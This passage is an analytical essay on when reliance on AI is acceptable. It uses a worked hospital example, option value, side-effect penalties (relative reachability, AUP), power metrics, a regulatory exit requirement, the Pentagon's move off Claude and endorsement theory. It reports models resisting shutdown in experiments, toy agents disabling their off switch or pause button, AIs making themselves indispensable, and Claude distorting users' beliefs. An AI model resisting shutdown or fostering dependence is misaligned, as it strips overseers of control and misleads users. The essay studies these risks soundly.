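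Thorstad finds the experimental evidence weak too. Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen models maths problems and told them partway through that asking for the next problem would trigger a shutdown. The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted between 88 and 95 percent of the time. Telling them to comply cut this to 2 percent for o3 and 0 for GPT-5, but only to 72 percent for Grok 4. A Google DeepMind team later eliminated the resistance in three leading models by explaining how to allow the shutdown. Thorstad also stresses that this was one task with no serious harm at stake. Newer models have since replaced o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, so the percentages are weak evidence of whether today's AIs resist shutdown.

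If Thorstad is right, obedience may be easier to achieve than many people fear. Caution is a separate matter, because Thorstad discusses AIs that resist shutdown, not AIs that people depend on too much to shut down. The hospital's AI doesn't need to want to survive to be hard to shut down, because the network became dependent on it by closing an office and hiring differently.

The demand for evidence does apply to one part of Carey and Everitt's argument. They show that an AI could make itself indispensable to avoid shutdown, but not that any AI does so. Thorstad also warns that safety measures have drawbacks. For instance, training an AI to be indifferent to how long it runs can make it pass up benefits that take longer to achieve. Caution would also require the network to pay for planners and drills that it hopes never to need.

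### When the thing is simply valuable

One objection is that losing anything valuable leaves people worse off. Hospitals would do terribly without antibiotics, and nobody takes that as a reason to be wary of antibiotics. If a high withdrawal loss were enough to condemn an AI, this standard would rule out the best AIs first.

Supporters of the view can answer this objection by subtracting net benefit from withdrawal loss. For the hospital network, only the dependence deficit of 35 patients a day then counts against the AI. An AI meets the condition of caution if removing it leaves a network no worse off than if it had never had the AI, even if the managers would hate to lose it.

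Even with this reply, caution is a very strict test. Electricity probably fails it, since a modern hospital in a long blackout would do worse than one that had always worked by gaslight and on paper. But few people would conclude that hospitals should not have been wired.

The hospital network shows what the condition misses. Suppose it withdraws the AI and climbs in a straight line from 70 patients a day back to 105 over 548 days, about eighteen months. Compared with never having adopted the AI, it falls short by 35 a day at the start and by nothing at the end, so the total shortfall is

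½ × 35 × 548 = 9,590 treatments.

While the AI was running, it added 35 treatments a day, so 274 days of use (9,590 / 35) offset the whole shortfall. If the AI ran for five years before the withdrawal, it added about 63,900 treatments, for a net gain of about 54,300. The AI fails the caution criterion but may still have done more good than harm.

More generally, with a daily benefit b, a deficit d just after withdrawal and a straight-line recovery over T days, the break-even point is dT / (2b) days of use. A ten-year recovery would take five years of benefit to offset, and if the network never recovered, no period of use would be long enough. The calculation also gives every treatment equal weight, though the network might have to turn away emergencies in the first weeks after withdrawal, while some of the extra patients treated because of the AI had come for routine operations. The losses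 would also fall mostly on different people from those who benefited.

Building the break-even idea into caution itself would bring back the problem that caution was meant to prevent. If U counted everything since the AI arrived, and not just the days after shutdown, the network would pass once the AI had run for 274 days. But past treatments don't reduce the loss facing a board that wants to stop the AI today. Over the 548 days of recovery, the network would treat an average of 87.5 patients a day instead of 140, which means 28,770 fewer treatments than if it kept the AI. The board has to weigh that loss, which is the same whether the AI has run for one year or ten. If a rival's AI could take over after 30 days, and the network treated 120 patients a day until then, switching would mean only 600 fewer treatments.

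So the break-even sum shows whether adopting the AI was worthwhile, and the exit test shows whether people are now free to stop using it. A defender of the exit test can accept that the network is 54,300 treatments ahead and still object that the supplier could start favouring short stays and the board could do little about it. How much that matters depends partly on how likely the supplier is to abuse its position, and partly on whether depending on its goodwill is bad in itself.

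### Exit as regulators test it

Since January 2025, the European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has required banks, insurers and other financial firms to have an exit strategy for technology services that support critical or important functions. This includes AI that a firm buys as a digital service. The firm must be able to end the contract without disrupting its business, breaking regulatory requirements or harming the continuity and quality of its service to clients. It must document its exit plans, test them sufficiently and review them periodically. It must also identify alternatives and plan how to move the service and its data to another provider or in-house.

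On paper, DORA's requirement is stricter than a bearable cost, since clients should not suffer at all. But a bank can meet much of it by arranging a second AI supplier, even if nobody at the bank could do the work without AI, so DORA mainly tests whether the bank can switch suppliers. Shelby asks whether a service could continue in a reduced or manual form, which comes closer to testing whether an organisation could stop using AI.

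The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators across the major economies, looks at the same problem for the financial system as a whole. A bank may have a sound exit plan that would fail if every other bank tried to move to the same alternative at once. The board's 2024 report, *The Financial Stability Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, listed dependence on a small number of suppliers among the main vulnerabilities. A 2025 follow-up, *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector*, covered how authorities could monitor substitutability, meaning how easily firms could replace a supplier, along with how critical and how concentrated the services are. It found that many authorities were at an early stage of monitoring and lacked comparable data.

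### The US government's move off Claude

In 2026 the US government tried to stop using Claude, an AI model on which parts of its military relied heavily. Claude, made by Anthropic, had until then been the only AI model approved for the Pentagon's classified networks. Anthropic refused to allow its use for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon insisted on being free to use it for all lawful purposes. *Top Pentagon official recalls the 'whoa moment'* (Ma, 2026) reports that the Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, had grown alarmed at what would happen if the software stopped working or refused a task during a military operation. The leadership realised that it might depend on one supplier "without another alternative".

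On February 27 President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Claude, with six months for the Pentagon to phase it out. In early March the Pentagon formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. CBS News' *Internal Pentagon memo orders military commanders to remove Anthropic AI technology* describes a March 6 memo that gave commanders 180 days to remove Anthropic's products and contractors the same time to stop using them in defence work. The memo allowed exemptions only for mission-critical activities with "no viable alternative", and only with a plan to reduce the risk.

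Replacing the model itself was the easy part. A source close to Palantir, the company that hosted Claude on the military's secure networks, told Scientific American, for *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*, that swapping one model for another was simple. The work lay in everything built around it. Military Times' *Hegseth wants Pentagon to dump Claude* (2026), a Reuters report, gives the details:

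- The head of one contractor estimated that certifying a replacement system for military networks could take 12 to 18 months.
- Palantir would have to rebuild parts of Maven, its software for intelligence analysis and targeting, because it used prompts and workflows made with Claude.
- Developers stood to lose the AI agents they had built to search large amounts of data.
- Some staff had gone back to querying datasets by hand, with tools such as Microsoft Excel.
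- Others were dragging their feet, and an information chief at one federal agency was betting on a settlement before the deadline.

Replacing Claude also carried a risk not listed in any contract. Users had learned where Claude tends to go wrong. Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon official who studies how people over-trust machines, told Scientific American that they might keep checking for Claude's mistakes while its replacement made different ones.

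The defence manufacturer Lockheed Martin forecast "minimal impacts" because none of its work depended on a single LLM supplier, according to KIOS's *Pentagon labels AI company Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026). This was the company's own prediction at the start of the process, but it fits the economics, in which the cost of switching depends on how the buyer has organised its work as well as on the product.

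Accounts of the Pentagon's progress conflict. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports that on September 10, after the deadline had passed, Michael said about 90 percent of the classified work had moved and that Maven had moved "months ago". On October 5 the Pentagon announced that it had stopped using Anthropic's products. But people familiar with the matter told the BBC that Claude had still been in use the week before, including in operations against Iran, and several described it as embedded in Maven, according to MyJoyOnline's *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*. Even on the official account, the exit took 220 days from the first order, about five weeks longer than planned. Michael had led the negotiations with Anthropic and had good reason to present the move as a success, while many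 of the sources who described difficulties liked Claude and wanted to keep it.

The Pentagon still does not use Claude, though the courts have split over the designations. On August 27 a federal judge in California ruled for Anthropic on one of them and on orders by eight other agencies to stop using its products, according to MeriTalk. On September 25 an appeals court in Washington upheld a second designation, made under a different law, so the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems and its contractors' defence work, according to MeriTalk's *DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI* (2026). Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and on November 18 the government urged the court to refuse, according to Foretek's *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (2026). On the civilian side, the government's purchasing agency removed Claude in February and announced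 its return after a court order of March 26, according to GSA (2026).

So the Pentagon could leave, but it took seven months and an order from the president, and it kept using Claude in a war in the meantime. No published figure gives the total cost. It is also unclear how the replacements compare. Michael told Vincent that Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" and found Grok much faster. In the same article, another official said that work that took four hours on government systems took 20 minutes at home with Claude, but blamed this on the government's AI platform, which did not let the official build agents or connect the AI to an inbox.

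The Pentagon switched from Claude to AIs from OpenAI, xAI and other companies, so the episode hardly tests what would happen if the Pentagon had to do without AI. The staff who went back to Excel are only slight evidence of that. Michael's remedy was to have several suppliers on the same terms, because "I need redundancy", as he said in the podcast Ma describes. Having several suppliers should make the next switch easier, but it does nothing to preserve the ability to analyse intelligence without AI. It may even speed the loss of that ability if it leads the military to use AI for more of the work.

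## The view that what was given up must be recoverable

The Pentagon replaced one AI with others in about seven months. Rebuilding a staff who can analyse intelligence without any AI might take years, and might be impossible once nobody is left to teach them. This difference is what matters on the view that what people gave up must be recoverable. On this view, it is acceptable for an AI to change a system greatly and be difficult to leave, provided people could eventually regain the states or options they would have had without it.

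The main reason to hold this view is that people may be wrong about what is good. A hospital board may find out that its AI neglects some patients, or may come to care about something it now ignores. It will then want options it has already given up. If the board knew exactly what it would want in ten years, it could give up everything else without regret.

### The price of a closed option

Economists worked out this reasoning for land. A government that develops a wild valley now can't get the wilderness back, but if it waits a year, it can still develop the valley then. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, Arrow and Fisher (1974) showed that preservation therefore has extra value if people will learn more about its benefits later. They called this quasi-option value, and many economists now call it option value.

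Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, restates the argument with two periods. Let B(1) be the second-period benefit of having developed the land and B(0) the benefit of having preserved it. Someone who has waited finds out which is larger and chooses it. Someone who ignores the coming information chooses whatever looks better on average. The difference is the option value:

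option value = E[max{B(0), B(1)}] − max{E[B(0)], E[B(1)]} ≥ 0

where E is the expected value. It is never negative, because choosing after learning can't be worse on average than choosing before. It also doesn't depend on any dislike of risk.

The hospital network faces such a choice if it still has its planning office and is deciding whether to close it. Suppose there is an 80 percent chance that the AI will keep working well, with the network treating 140 patients a day, and a 20 percent chance that the AI will turn out to be unusable. If the AI is unusable, the network could treat 105 patients a day with the office but only 70 without it.

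- Office closed: 0.8 × 140 + 0.2 × 70 = 126 patients a day.
- Office kept: 0.8 × 140 + 0.2 × 105 = 133 patients a day.

The option is worth 7 patients a day in the later period. A board that ignored what it would learn would expect to treat 126 patients a day whether or not it kept the office, so it would close the office to save any amount of money. If both periods are equally long, a board that took the learning into account would keep the office as long as that meant giving up fewer than 7 treatments a day. Going without the AI in the first period would lose 35 treatments a day, so the board would do that only if the later period were more than five times as long as the first. Option value is therefore a better argument for keeping a fallback alongside an AI than for delaying the AI.

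Fisher stresses that postponing a decision has value only if people learn by waiting. Hanemann (1985) points out in *Quasi-Option Value* that Arrow and Fisher assumed the information would arrive whether or not the development went ahead. Hospitals learn much of what they know about an AI by using it, so a board that waits without one may learn nothing. Waiting can also do permanent harm, since a patient who dies while the board deliberates is as permanent a loss as a closed office. The OECD notes that the benefits of acting and the costs of a policy may both be irreversible.

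People may later learn about their own values as well as the facts. *Option and Non-Use Values of Environmental Assets* (1992) applies option value to uncertainty about future preferences and finds that, under certain conditions, option value works like a lower discount rate, giving future benefits more weight today.

### Counting the states that remain within reach

AI safety researchers came to a similar idea from a practical problem. Designers can't list everything that a robot must not break on the way to its goal. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, proposed subtracting a general penalty from the robot's reward whenever it puts states of the world out of reach. They define the reachability of state y from state x as

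R(x; y) = max E[γᴺ]

where N is the number of steps from x to y, the maximum is over all ways of acting, and γ is a number up to 1 that makes slow routes count for less. If there is no route, R is zero. Relative reachability then compares the current state s with a baseline state s′:

d(s; s′) = (1/|S|) × Σ max{R(s′; y) − R(s; y), 0}

The sum runs over all |S| possible states y, so d is the average loss of reachability. Gains for some states do not cancel losses for others. A simpler penalty would depend only on whether the robot could get back to the baseline. Any irreversible act would then incur the maximum penalty, so a robot that had broken one vase would have no reason to avoid breaking more.

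In the hospital network, one of the states y is "105 patients a day, planned by people". If the network had never used the AI, it would already be in this state, and R would be 1. After years with the AI, it needs about eighteen months to get there. If γ is 0.95 a month, R is 0.95¹⁸, or about 0.40, so this state adds 0.60 to the sum. If γ is 1, the state adds nothing, because a certain recovery counts fully even if it takes eighty years. If nobody is left who can teach planning, the state adds 1 for either value of γ.

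The choice of γ therefore expresses how much a slow recovery matters. As Krakovna and colleagues acknowledge, relative reachability does not account for what must be given up to recover. The network would forgo 9,590 treatments on its way back to 105, but relative reachability would give the same result if the network recovered in eighteen months without giving up anything.

### Preserving the ability to pursue other goals

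*Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) considers which goals an AI can still achieve, instead of which states it can still reach. Designers often give an AI a slightly wrong goal and correct it later, but the correction is little use if the AI has already made the right goal unattainable. Nobody knows the right goal in advance, so the AI should preserve its ability to pursue many different goals. This can protect its ability to pursue the right one too, because such abilities tend to rise and fall together. For example, wrecking an expensive machine in a factory would hinder almost any goal the AI might later be given there.

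In their method, attainable utility preservation (AUP), the designers add a set of auxiliary goals. Qᵢ(s, a) is how well the AI could do at auxiliary goal i from now on if it took action a in state s, and ∅ means doing nothing.

penalty(s, a) = Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

AUP reward(s, a) = R(s, a) − λ × penalty(s, a) / Σ Qᵢ(s, ∅)

Here R is the reward for the main task, and λ sets how cautious the AI is. For instance, the hospital's AI might have three auxiliary goals: many treatments, short waits, and rotas drawn up by people. If it leaves the planning office alone, it could score 10 on each. If it closes the office, it could score 14, 10 and 4. The changes in score add up to a penalty of 4 + 0 + 6 = 10, and with λ = 0.6 the AI loses 0.6 × 10/30 = 0.2 of its reward.

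The 4 in that sum comes from an improvement. AUP penalises gains because an AI that avoids being switched off also becomes more able to pursue its goals, and a penalty on losses alone would not discourage this. Krakovna and colleagues observe that penalising every difference can also hinder desirable changes. This is a serious defect in a test for telling improvement from dependence, since AUP would penalise an AI that greatly helps a hospital much as it would one that greatly disrupts it.

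Turner and colleagues tested AUP in five small grid worlds, in which an agent could, for example, push a crate irreversibly into a corner or disable its own off switch. An ordinary agent pushed the crate into the corner. AUP agents that planned ahead behaved as intended in all five worlds, although their auxiliary goals were random, and as few as five such goals were enough to avoid side effects. An AUP agent that did not plan ahead disabled its off switch, because it compared outcomes only one step ahead and the consequence came later. Skills fade over years, so a hospital's AI would have to look much further ahead than the nine steps these planners used.

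In AUP, designers fix the level of caution, λ, beforehand. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) instead adjusts it while the AI is running, with guarantees on how often undesirable outcomes occur in the long run. Somebody still has to decide which outcomes are undesirable, and they could easily omit a slow loss of skill.

A deeper difficulty is that relative reachability and AUP both measure what the AI could bring about, as *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* points out. By either measure, an AI that could retrain the hospital's planners in a month would have closed off very little, even though the network would lose that means of retraining them if it lost the AI.

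Turner's later idea of non-obstruction, from 2020, concerns what people can do. An AI is non-obstructive for a set of goals if turning it on makes people no worse at achieving any of them:

V_P(on) ≥ V_P(off) for every goal P in the set

where V_P is how well people could expect to do if they pursued P. For the goal of treating as many patients as possible, the hospital's AI passes, with 140 against 105. Now take the goal of having people decide who is treated first. Staff who wanted that today would have to stop the AI and treat 70 patients a day, while without the AI's arrival they could have had it at 105. The AI obstructs this goal. The verdict therefore depends on which goals are in the set. Turner leaves out goals such as never activating any AI, which every AI would obstruct, but a wish for human decisions about patients is harder to dismiss. The time horizon matters as well. Turner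 suggests a period such as a year, and in that time the planners would hardly have forgotten anything.

Carey and Everitt give a formal version in which people's values and behaviour may change, and the AI must do at least as well as shutting down under every listed change. They prove that an AI passes for all changes that leave people equally vigilant if and only if it obeys shutdown requests and ensures that people make them when needed. But "off" now means stopping the AI after people have come to depend on it, so the comparison is 140 against 70. An AI can therefore pass by making itself indispensable, although caution closes this loophole.

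### How the baseline changes the verdict

Turner's version and Carey and Everitt's differ mainly in their baseline. Researchers on side effects have compared three baselines, and each gives a different result for the hospital network. Just after the AI is withdrawn, the network treats 70 patients a day. Assume that its dependence deficit of 35 built up evenly over 60 months, as the AI took over a little more each month.

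| Baseline | Patients per day without the AI | Loss at 70 |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state: the network before the AI | 100 | 30 |
| Inaction: today, had the AI never acted | 105 | 35 |
| Stepwise inaction: today, had the AI only skipped its latest monthly step | about 70.6 | about 0.6 |

The starting state is the easiest baseline to document, but using it attributes every later change to the AI. If a shortage of nurses would have cut the network to 60 patients a day anyway, comparison with the starting state still gives a loss of 30, while comparison with the inaction baseline gives a gain of 10. An AI trained with the starting state as its baseline may also try to prevent changes it didn't cause. Krakovna and colleagues built a toy sushi restaurant in which a dish travels on a belt towards a hungry customer. Since eating the sushi is irreversible, agents penalised for departing from the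 starting state took the dish off the belt. The hospital's AI would have a similar reason to obstruct new equipment that made the old procedures impossible.

The inaction baseline avoids this but gives agents an incentive to undo good work. In another toy world, an agent earned a reward for lifting a vase off a belt before it fell and broke. Some agents took the reward and then put the vase back, because in the baseline the vase would have broken. A hospital AI trained this way might rescue a failing clinic, collect its reward and then let it fail.

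Krakovna et al. and Turner et al. both favour the stepwise baseline, which penalises each change once, when the AI makes it. This removed both problems in their experiments. But it is the worst of the three baselines for judging dependence. A board that allowed a loss of one patient a day per step would approve all sixty steps and end up 35 patients short.

The stepwise baseline also gets worse as dependence grows. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of an AI driving along a winding road. If it did nothing for a moment, the car would crash, so it gets no penalty for spilling the passenger's coffee. Similarly, once nobody at the hospital can assign beds, the AI would cause chaos by doing nothing for a day, so almost anything else it does looks harmless by comparison.

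Treating training an AI and judging one as different tasks resolves part of the disagreement. Putting the vase back is a problem only if the AI is pursuing the baseline. A board that checks the network every few years can use the inaction baseline without giving the AI an incentive to match it. It is also the baseline that fits recoverability, which concerns what people would have had without the AI.

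### Measuring what people can attain

Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, measure human options directly. They want an AI to increase people's power to attain a wide range of possible goals, without guessing which goals people actually have. In their later version, *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, C is a person's chance of attaining a goal, reduced for delay, and C is 1 for a goal already attained. The person's power, in bits, is

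I = log₂ Σ C²

with the sum taken over all possible goals. They define the goals so that every state of the world fulfils at least one, so the sum always includes a 1 and I is never negative.

Squaring rewards reliability. Someone who can choose between two certain outcomes scores 1 + 1 = 2 inside the logarithm, while four outcomes at even odds score only 4 × 0.25 = 1. The exponent could be any number above 1. Heitzig and Potham choose 2 partly for symmetry: a person who fully controls which of k outcomes occurs has log₂ k bits, and on the same formula a person facing k equally likely outcomes with no influence over them has −log₂ k. (That second case drops the goal already attained.)

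This example concerns a ward manager in the hospital network and ignores delays. One goal is already attained, and the others are things she might want for her ward, such as opening more beds or shortening waits.

| | Further goals | Sum of squared chances | Power in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the AI | 4 at 0.7 | 1 + 4 × 0.49 = 2.96 | 1.57 |
| With the AI | 8 at 0.9 | 1 + 8 × 0.81 = 7.48 | 2.90 |
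| After withdrawal | 4 at 0.4 | 1 + 4 × 0.16 = 1.64 | 0.71 |

If she would still have 1.57 bits today without the AI, her net benefit is about 1.3 bits and her dependence deficit is about 0.9 bits. Unlike relative reachability, the measure lets new options make up for lost ones, and unlike AUP, it doesn't penalise improvement.

The measure registers dependence only if the AI's model of the world includes the possibility of losing the AI. If the model treats the AI as always available, the manager scores 2.90 bits, whatever she could do without it. Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that discouraging dependence needs an extra adjustment, such as adding to the model the possibility that the AI will fail, act at random or even turn against human power.

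The adjustment may have to be large. If there is a 10 percent chance that the AI stops before the manager attains her goals, her chance of attaining each of four goals is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.85, and her chance for each of the four that need the AI is 0.81. Her power is 2.70 bits. If she had kept her old skills, her fallback chance would be 0.7 instead of 0.4, and her power would be 2.75 bits. The AI would gain only 0.05 bits at that moment by preserving her skills, and might easily find something better to do. The full objective also covers the time after the failure and gives extra weight to periods of low power, so it would give her skills more weight than this calculation does, by an amount that depends on its settings.

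It also gives extra weight to people with little power. For a group, the measure is

P = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξI)

where a larger ξ means more concern for those with least. Suppose that the AI raises one manager from 1.57 to 2.90 bits and pushes another down from 1.57 to 0.71. Their combined bits rise from 3.13 to 3.62, but with ξ = 1, P falls from 0.57 to 0.43. An AI that maximised P would not make this trade.

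Such an AI could still be hard to leave. *A Fair Objective* works through a case in which the AI can disable its own pause button. In one simulation, a person has 100 bits of power with the AI and 90 without it, and the AI leaves the button working only if it expects the person to press it less than about one time in eleven. A wider gap makes the AI less willing to leave the button working. It therefore resists being paused most where people would lose most from a pause, the opposite of what the exit test requires. The paper also mentions using the measure as a limit, for example by forbidding the AI to let aggregate power fall below its starting level, though an AI may be unable to comply.

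There is little evidence that the approach works. In all five training runs of the 2025 test, a robot in a small grid world learned to fetch a key, unlock a door and step aside so that a person could pass, without knowing where the person wanted to go. But the person had no skills to lose, so the test can't show whether the robot would preserve a person's skills.

### Eradicating a disease

Some irreversible changes are plainly good. If an AI plans a campaign that permanently wipes out a disease, every state in which somebody has the disease becomes unreachable. If those make up half of the states in the calculation, and all the states were fully reachable before, relative reachability gives a penalty of 0.5. It would give the same penalty if the AI had wiped out half of everything people value.

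Krakovna and colleagues would reply that a large enough reward can outweigh the penalty, so an agent can still break eggs to make an omelette. They also suggest giving more weight to states that people value. Both replies work only if somebody has judged the rewards or weights correctly, and the case for recoverability began from the worry that people may get such judgements wrong.

The formula for option value gives a better reply. If a world without the disease is better whatever people might learn, then learning won't change their choice. E[max] then equals max[E], and the option of bringing the disease back is worth nothing. Recoverability should therefore cover only what people might have reason to want again. The planning office qualifies because there is a 20 percent chance that the network will need it.

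Eradication still involves dependence, despite this reply. After smallpox disappeared, countries stopped routine vaccination, so most people born since then have no immunity, and an outbreak now could spread faster than one in 1970. People therefore need vaccine and the knowledge of how to make more, though nobody needs to be able to restore smallpox. Similarly, the hospital network can give up its old paper forms if it keeps the ability to plan.

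People can also be wrong when they are sure they will never want something back. Engineers drained wetlands for generations, believing they were improving wasteland, and governments now pay to restore some of them. The reply is convincing for a deadly disease because it is hard to imagine learning anything in the disease's favour, but few changes to a hospital or a public office are as clear.

### When nobody knows what would have happened

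The inaction baseline becomes harder to estimate as time passes. After five years, the network can compare itself with similar hospitals that never adopted an AI. After twenty, there may be none left, or only a few that are too small or remote for a fair comparison. If plausible estimates of the baseline range from 60 to 130 patients a day, the network's dependence deficit is between −10 and 60, which is too wide a range to establish whether a deficit exists.

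The baseline may also be unclear. A network that had turned down this AI would probably have bought another. If the other AI would have let it treat 138 patients a day, the net benefit of the present AI is only 2 and the deficit is 68. If the baseline is a network with no AI at all, both are 35. The first comparison measures the effect of choosing this supplier and the second measures the effect of using AI, so anyone who reports a deficit needs to say which they mean.

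Defenders of recoverability can reply that a health service could leave a few hospitals without the AI, to show what the others could have been and to preserve people able to teach planning. Patients at those hospitals would be worse off, since a network of this size provides 35 fewer treatments a day without the AI. But a hospital that had kept its skills might still be unable to return to working without AI on its own if every other hospital had reorganised around it.

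An easier solution is to set a floor instead of estimating the baseline. The board could require that the network be able to handle every emergency on the night the AI stops and return to 100 patients a day within a year. Drills can check the first requirement, and trial retraining can give some evidence about the second. But a network that meets this floor might still be worse off than if it had never adopted the AI, and the board would have to choose the floor without knowing how much worse off.

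## The view that people must endorse the change on reflection

Suppose the hospital network's board tells its patients and staff everything it knows. The AI lets the network treat 140 patients a day, and if the AI suddenly stopped, the network could treat only 70. Training enough planners to guarantee a return to 100 within a year would use up money that could pay for more nurses. The patients and staff think this over and choose the nurses. The network now does badly on retained ability, exit cost and recoverability, but its patients and staff chose this knowingly. On the view that people must endorse the change on reflection, outsiders have no good reason to call this dependence harmful.

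People often choose to depend on others. Someone who joins a religious order, for example, lets another person direct most of their day. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003) describes a dispute about such choices. Some philosophers hold that a person under tight constraints is not autonomous, even if she accepted them freely. Their critics reply that this reserves the word "autonomous" for ways of life that match the ideals of a particular political theory. Defenders of reflective endorsement can raise the same objection to the other tests, each of which assumes that some kind of independence is worth the sacrifices it requires for everyone.

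Requiring people to endorse the change on reflection can also identify harmful dependence that the other tests miss. Suppose a man spends every evening with a chatbot, loses no skill by using it, and could give it up without being worse off. If he would be dismayed when he thought honestly about those evenings, his dependence would still fail this test.

### Wanting to be moved by a want

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt gave an influential account of endorsement in 1971. People have first-order desires, such as wanting a drink, and second-order desires, which are about their own desires. A second-order volition is a desire for a particular desire to move one to act. Pomona College's course notes on Frankfurt illustrate this with two characters. The unwilling addict wants the drug but does not want to act on that desire, so he can truthfully say that "a force other than his own" moves him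 to take it. The "wanton" also has conflicting desires but does not care which of them moves him to act.

Two radiologists might both read the AI's draft report before they look at the scan. One is happy to work this way. The other keeps resolving to look at the scan first but opens the draft anyway. They rely on the AI equally and may have lost the same amount of skill, but only the second rejects her dependence.

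The Stanford Encyclopedia sets out two main objections to Frankfurt's account. One is that "identifying" with a desire is ambiguous. If it means only acknowledging the desire as part of oneself, an addict can do that with an addiction. If it means approving of the desire, people fail to identify with many traits that are plainly their own. The other is a regress. If a desire needs a higher-order judgement to be authentic, that judgement seems to need a still higher one, and manipulation may have tainted all of them.

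John Christman tried to stop the regress by looking at how a person came to have a desire. Under the condition he proposed in 1991, a desire is someone's own if they did not resist the process that produced it, or would not have resisted had they paid attention to it. They must also be able to reflect on that process without self-deception. Suppose the radiologist came to trust the drafts after a year of comparing them with her own readings. She would probably accept that history. She might not accept it if she learned that the software had delayed the scan by a few seconds so that she would read the draft first, even though her present preference could be the same in both cases.

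This condition deals most clearly with extreme influences, such as hypnosis or brainwashing. Christman (2025), in *Notes to Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy*, mentions factors that prevent reflection altogether and doubts that they affect typical victims of oppression. An AI that flatters its users or saves them effort does not prevent reflection either, so people would have to notice its influence and judge it for themselves.

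### What humanity would want

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) applied a similar idea to all of humanity. He did not trust anyone, including the programmers, to write down the right values for a superintelligent AI, so he proposed that the AI first work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were closer to the people they wish they were, and "had grown up farther together". It would then act where these extrapolated wishes agreed.

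His simplest example is Fred, who asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond. The diamond is in box B. Giving Fred box A follows his decision but not his volition, since he would choose B if he knew one more fact. Most questions are harder, and Yudkowsky named three ways in which an extrapolation can become unreliable:

- **Spread:** the person's wishes could develop in several directions, and nobody can predict which.
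- **Muddle:** the wishes contradict each other, as when someone would complain about getting a banana and also about not getting one.
- **Distance:** the extrapolated wish is hard to explain to the person as they are now.

Distance matters most for judging dependence. If patients would object to the hospital's AI as soon as they heard that it favours short stays, the distance is short, and the board can check by telling them. If they would approve of it only after years of studying hospital management, the distance is much greater, and the claim that they would approve is hard to test. Yudkowsky warned against going beyond what a friend would readily agree to, because people are too bad at extrapolating and too fond of running other people's lives. If someone has heard the argument and still disagrees, their objection should stand. By this standard, a hospital or an AI company should ask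 people whenever it can, and should not use an imagined endorsement to overrule a real objection.

### A developer's rule for acceptable reliance

In *Claude's Constitution*, the document Anthropic uses to shape Claude's values and behaviour, Askell and Carlsmith write that "acceptable forms of reliance are those that a person would endorse on reflection." For instance, someone who asks for code may not want to learn how to write it. Claude can then provide the code, even if the person will need to ask for help again.

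The case is different if the person has said they want to improve their abilities, or if Claude can reasonably infer that the dependence is not in their interest. When someone relies on Claude for emotional support, Claude can give it while showing that it cares about the person having other good sources of support. Askell and Carlsmith warn against technology that serves people's short-term interests at the expense of their long-term ones, but they also want Claude to avoid paternalism.

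The rule refers to a person's interest as well as their endorsement, which matters because people can endorse what is bad for them. It is also hard for an AI to apply, because the AI usually has to predict what someone would endorse, often from a single conversation, and has to judge people's reliance on itself. Askell and Carlsmith describe how Anthropic wants Claude to behave, and Anthropic acknowledges that Claude may not always behave that way.

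### What users like and what they regret

*Who's in Charge?*, a study led by a researcher at Anthropic and published in January 2026, provides evidence of how approval and endorsement can come apart. In its terms, a person is "situationally disempowered" the more any of these is true of them:

1. they have a false picture of the world;
2. they judge what is good or important in ways that do not reflect their own values;
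3. they act, or someone acts for them, against those values.

Suppose someone is deciding whether to support a building project that would clear a forest. An AI could distort their beliefs by convincing them that the forest is scrubland. It could pressure them into ranking economic needs above nature when they do not really hold that view. Or it could draft a public comment for them that misstates their position. In the last case, they understand the situation and know what they value, but their action does not express it. Under this definition, handing over a decision is not disempowering in itself, which fits the idea that people may rightly choose to depend on AI.

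The researchers used Claude models to screen and rate 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from December 12 to 19, 2025. They could seldom tell a person's deeper values from a transcript, so they mostly measured the potential for disempowerment. A doctor, for example, has the potential to disempower a patient whether or not the doctor ever does so. When the researchers compared the models' ratings with human ratings on a four-level scale, more than 95 percent were within one level.

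Severe potential was rare. Its most common kind, the potential to distort beliefs, appeared in 0.076 percent of conversations, where Claude might, for example, confirm a user's belief that spies were following them. At 100 million conversations a day, that would be about 76,000. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8 percent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in less than 1 percent of those about software development.

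The researchers also looked for signs of actual harm. They found distorted actions in 0.018 percent of conversations and distorted beliefs in 0.048 percent. Some users sent partners or relatives messages that Claude had written, then came back upset and said things like "it wasn't me". Most of those who had adopted false beliefs expressed no regret, because they still held those beliefs.

A separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations, from late 2024 to late 2025, included users' thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings. For each of the three kinds of disempowerment, conversations with moderate or severe potential had a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than the average conversation. But approval was well below average when there were signs that a user's actions or value judgements had actually become distorted, though it stayed above average when users had adopted false beliefs.

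These ratings show why momentary approval is weak evidence of endorsement. A user may like a message before sending it and regret it an hour later. Someone can also like a hundred such messages, one at a time, without ever considering whether they want to need help every time they write to their partner. And people who have been misled may approve because they don't know they were misled, so asking them again the next day would not help.

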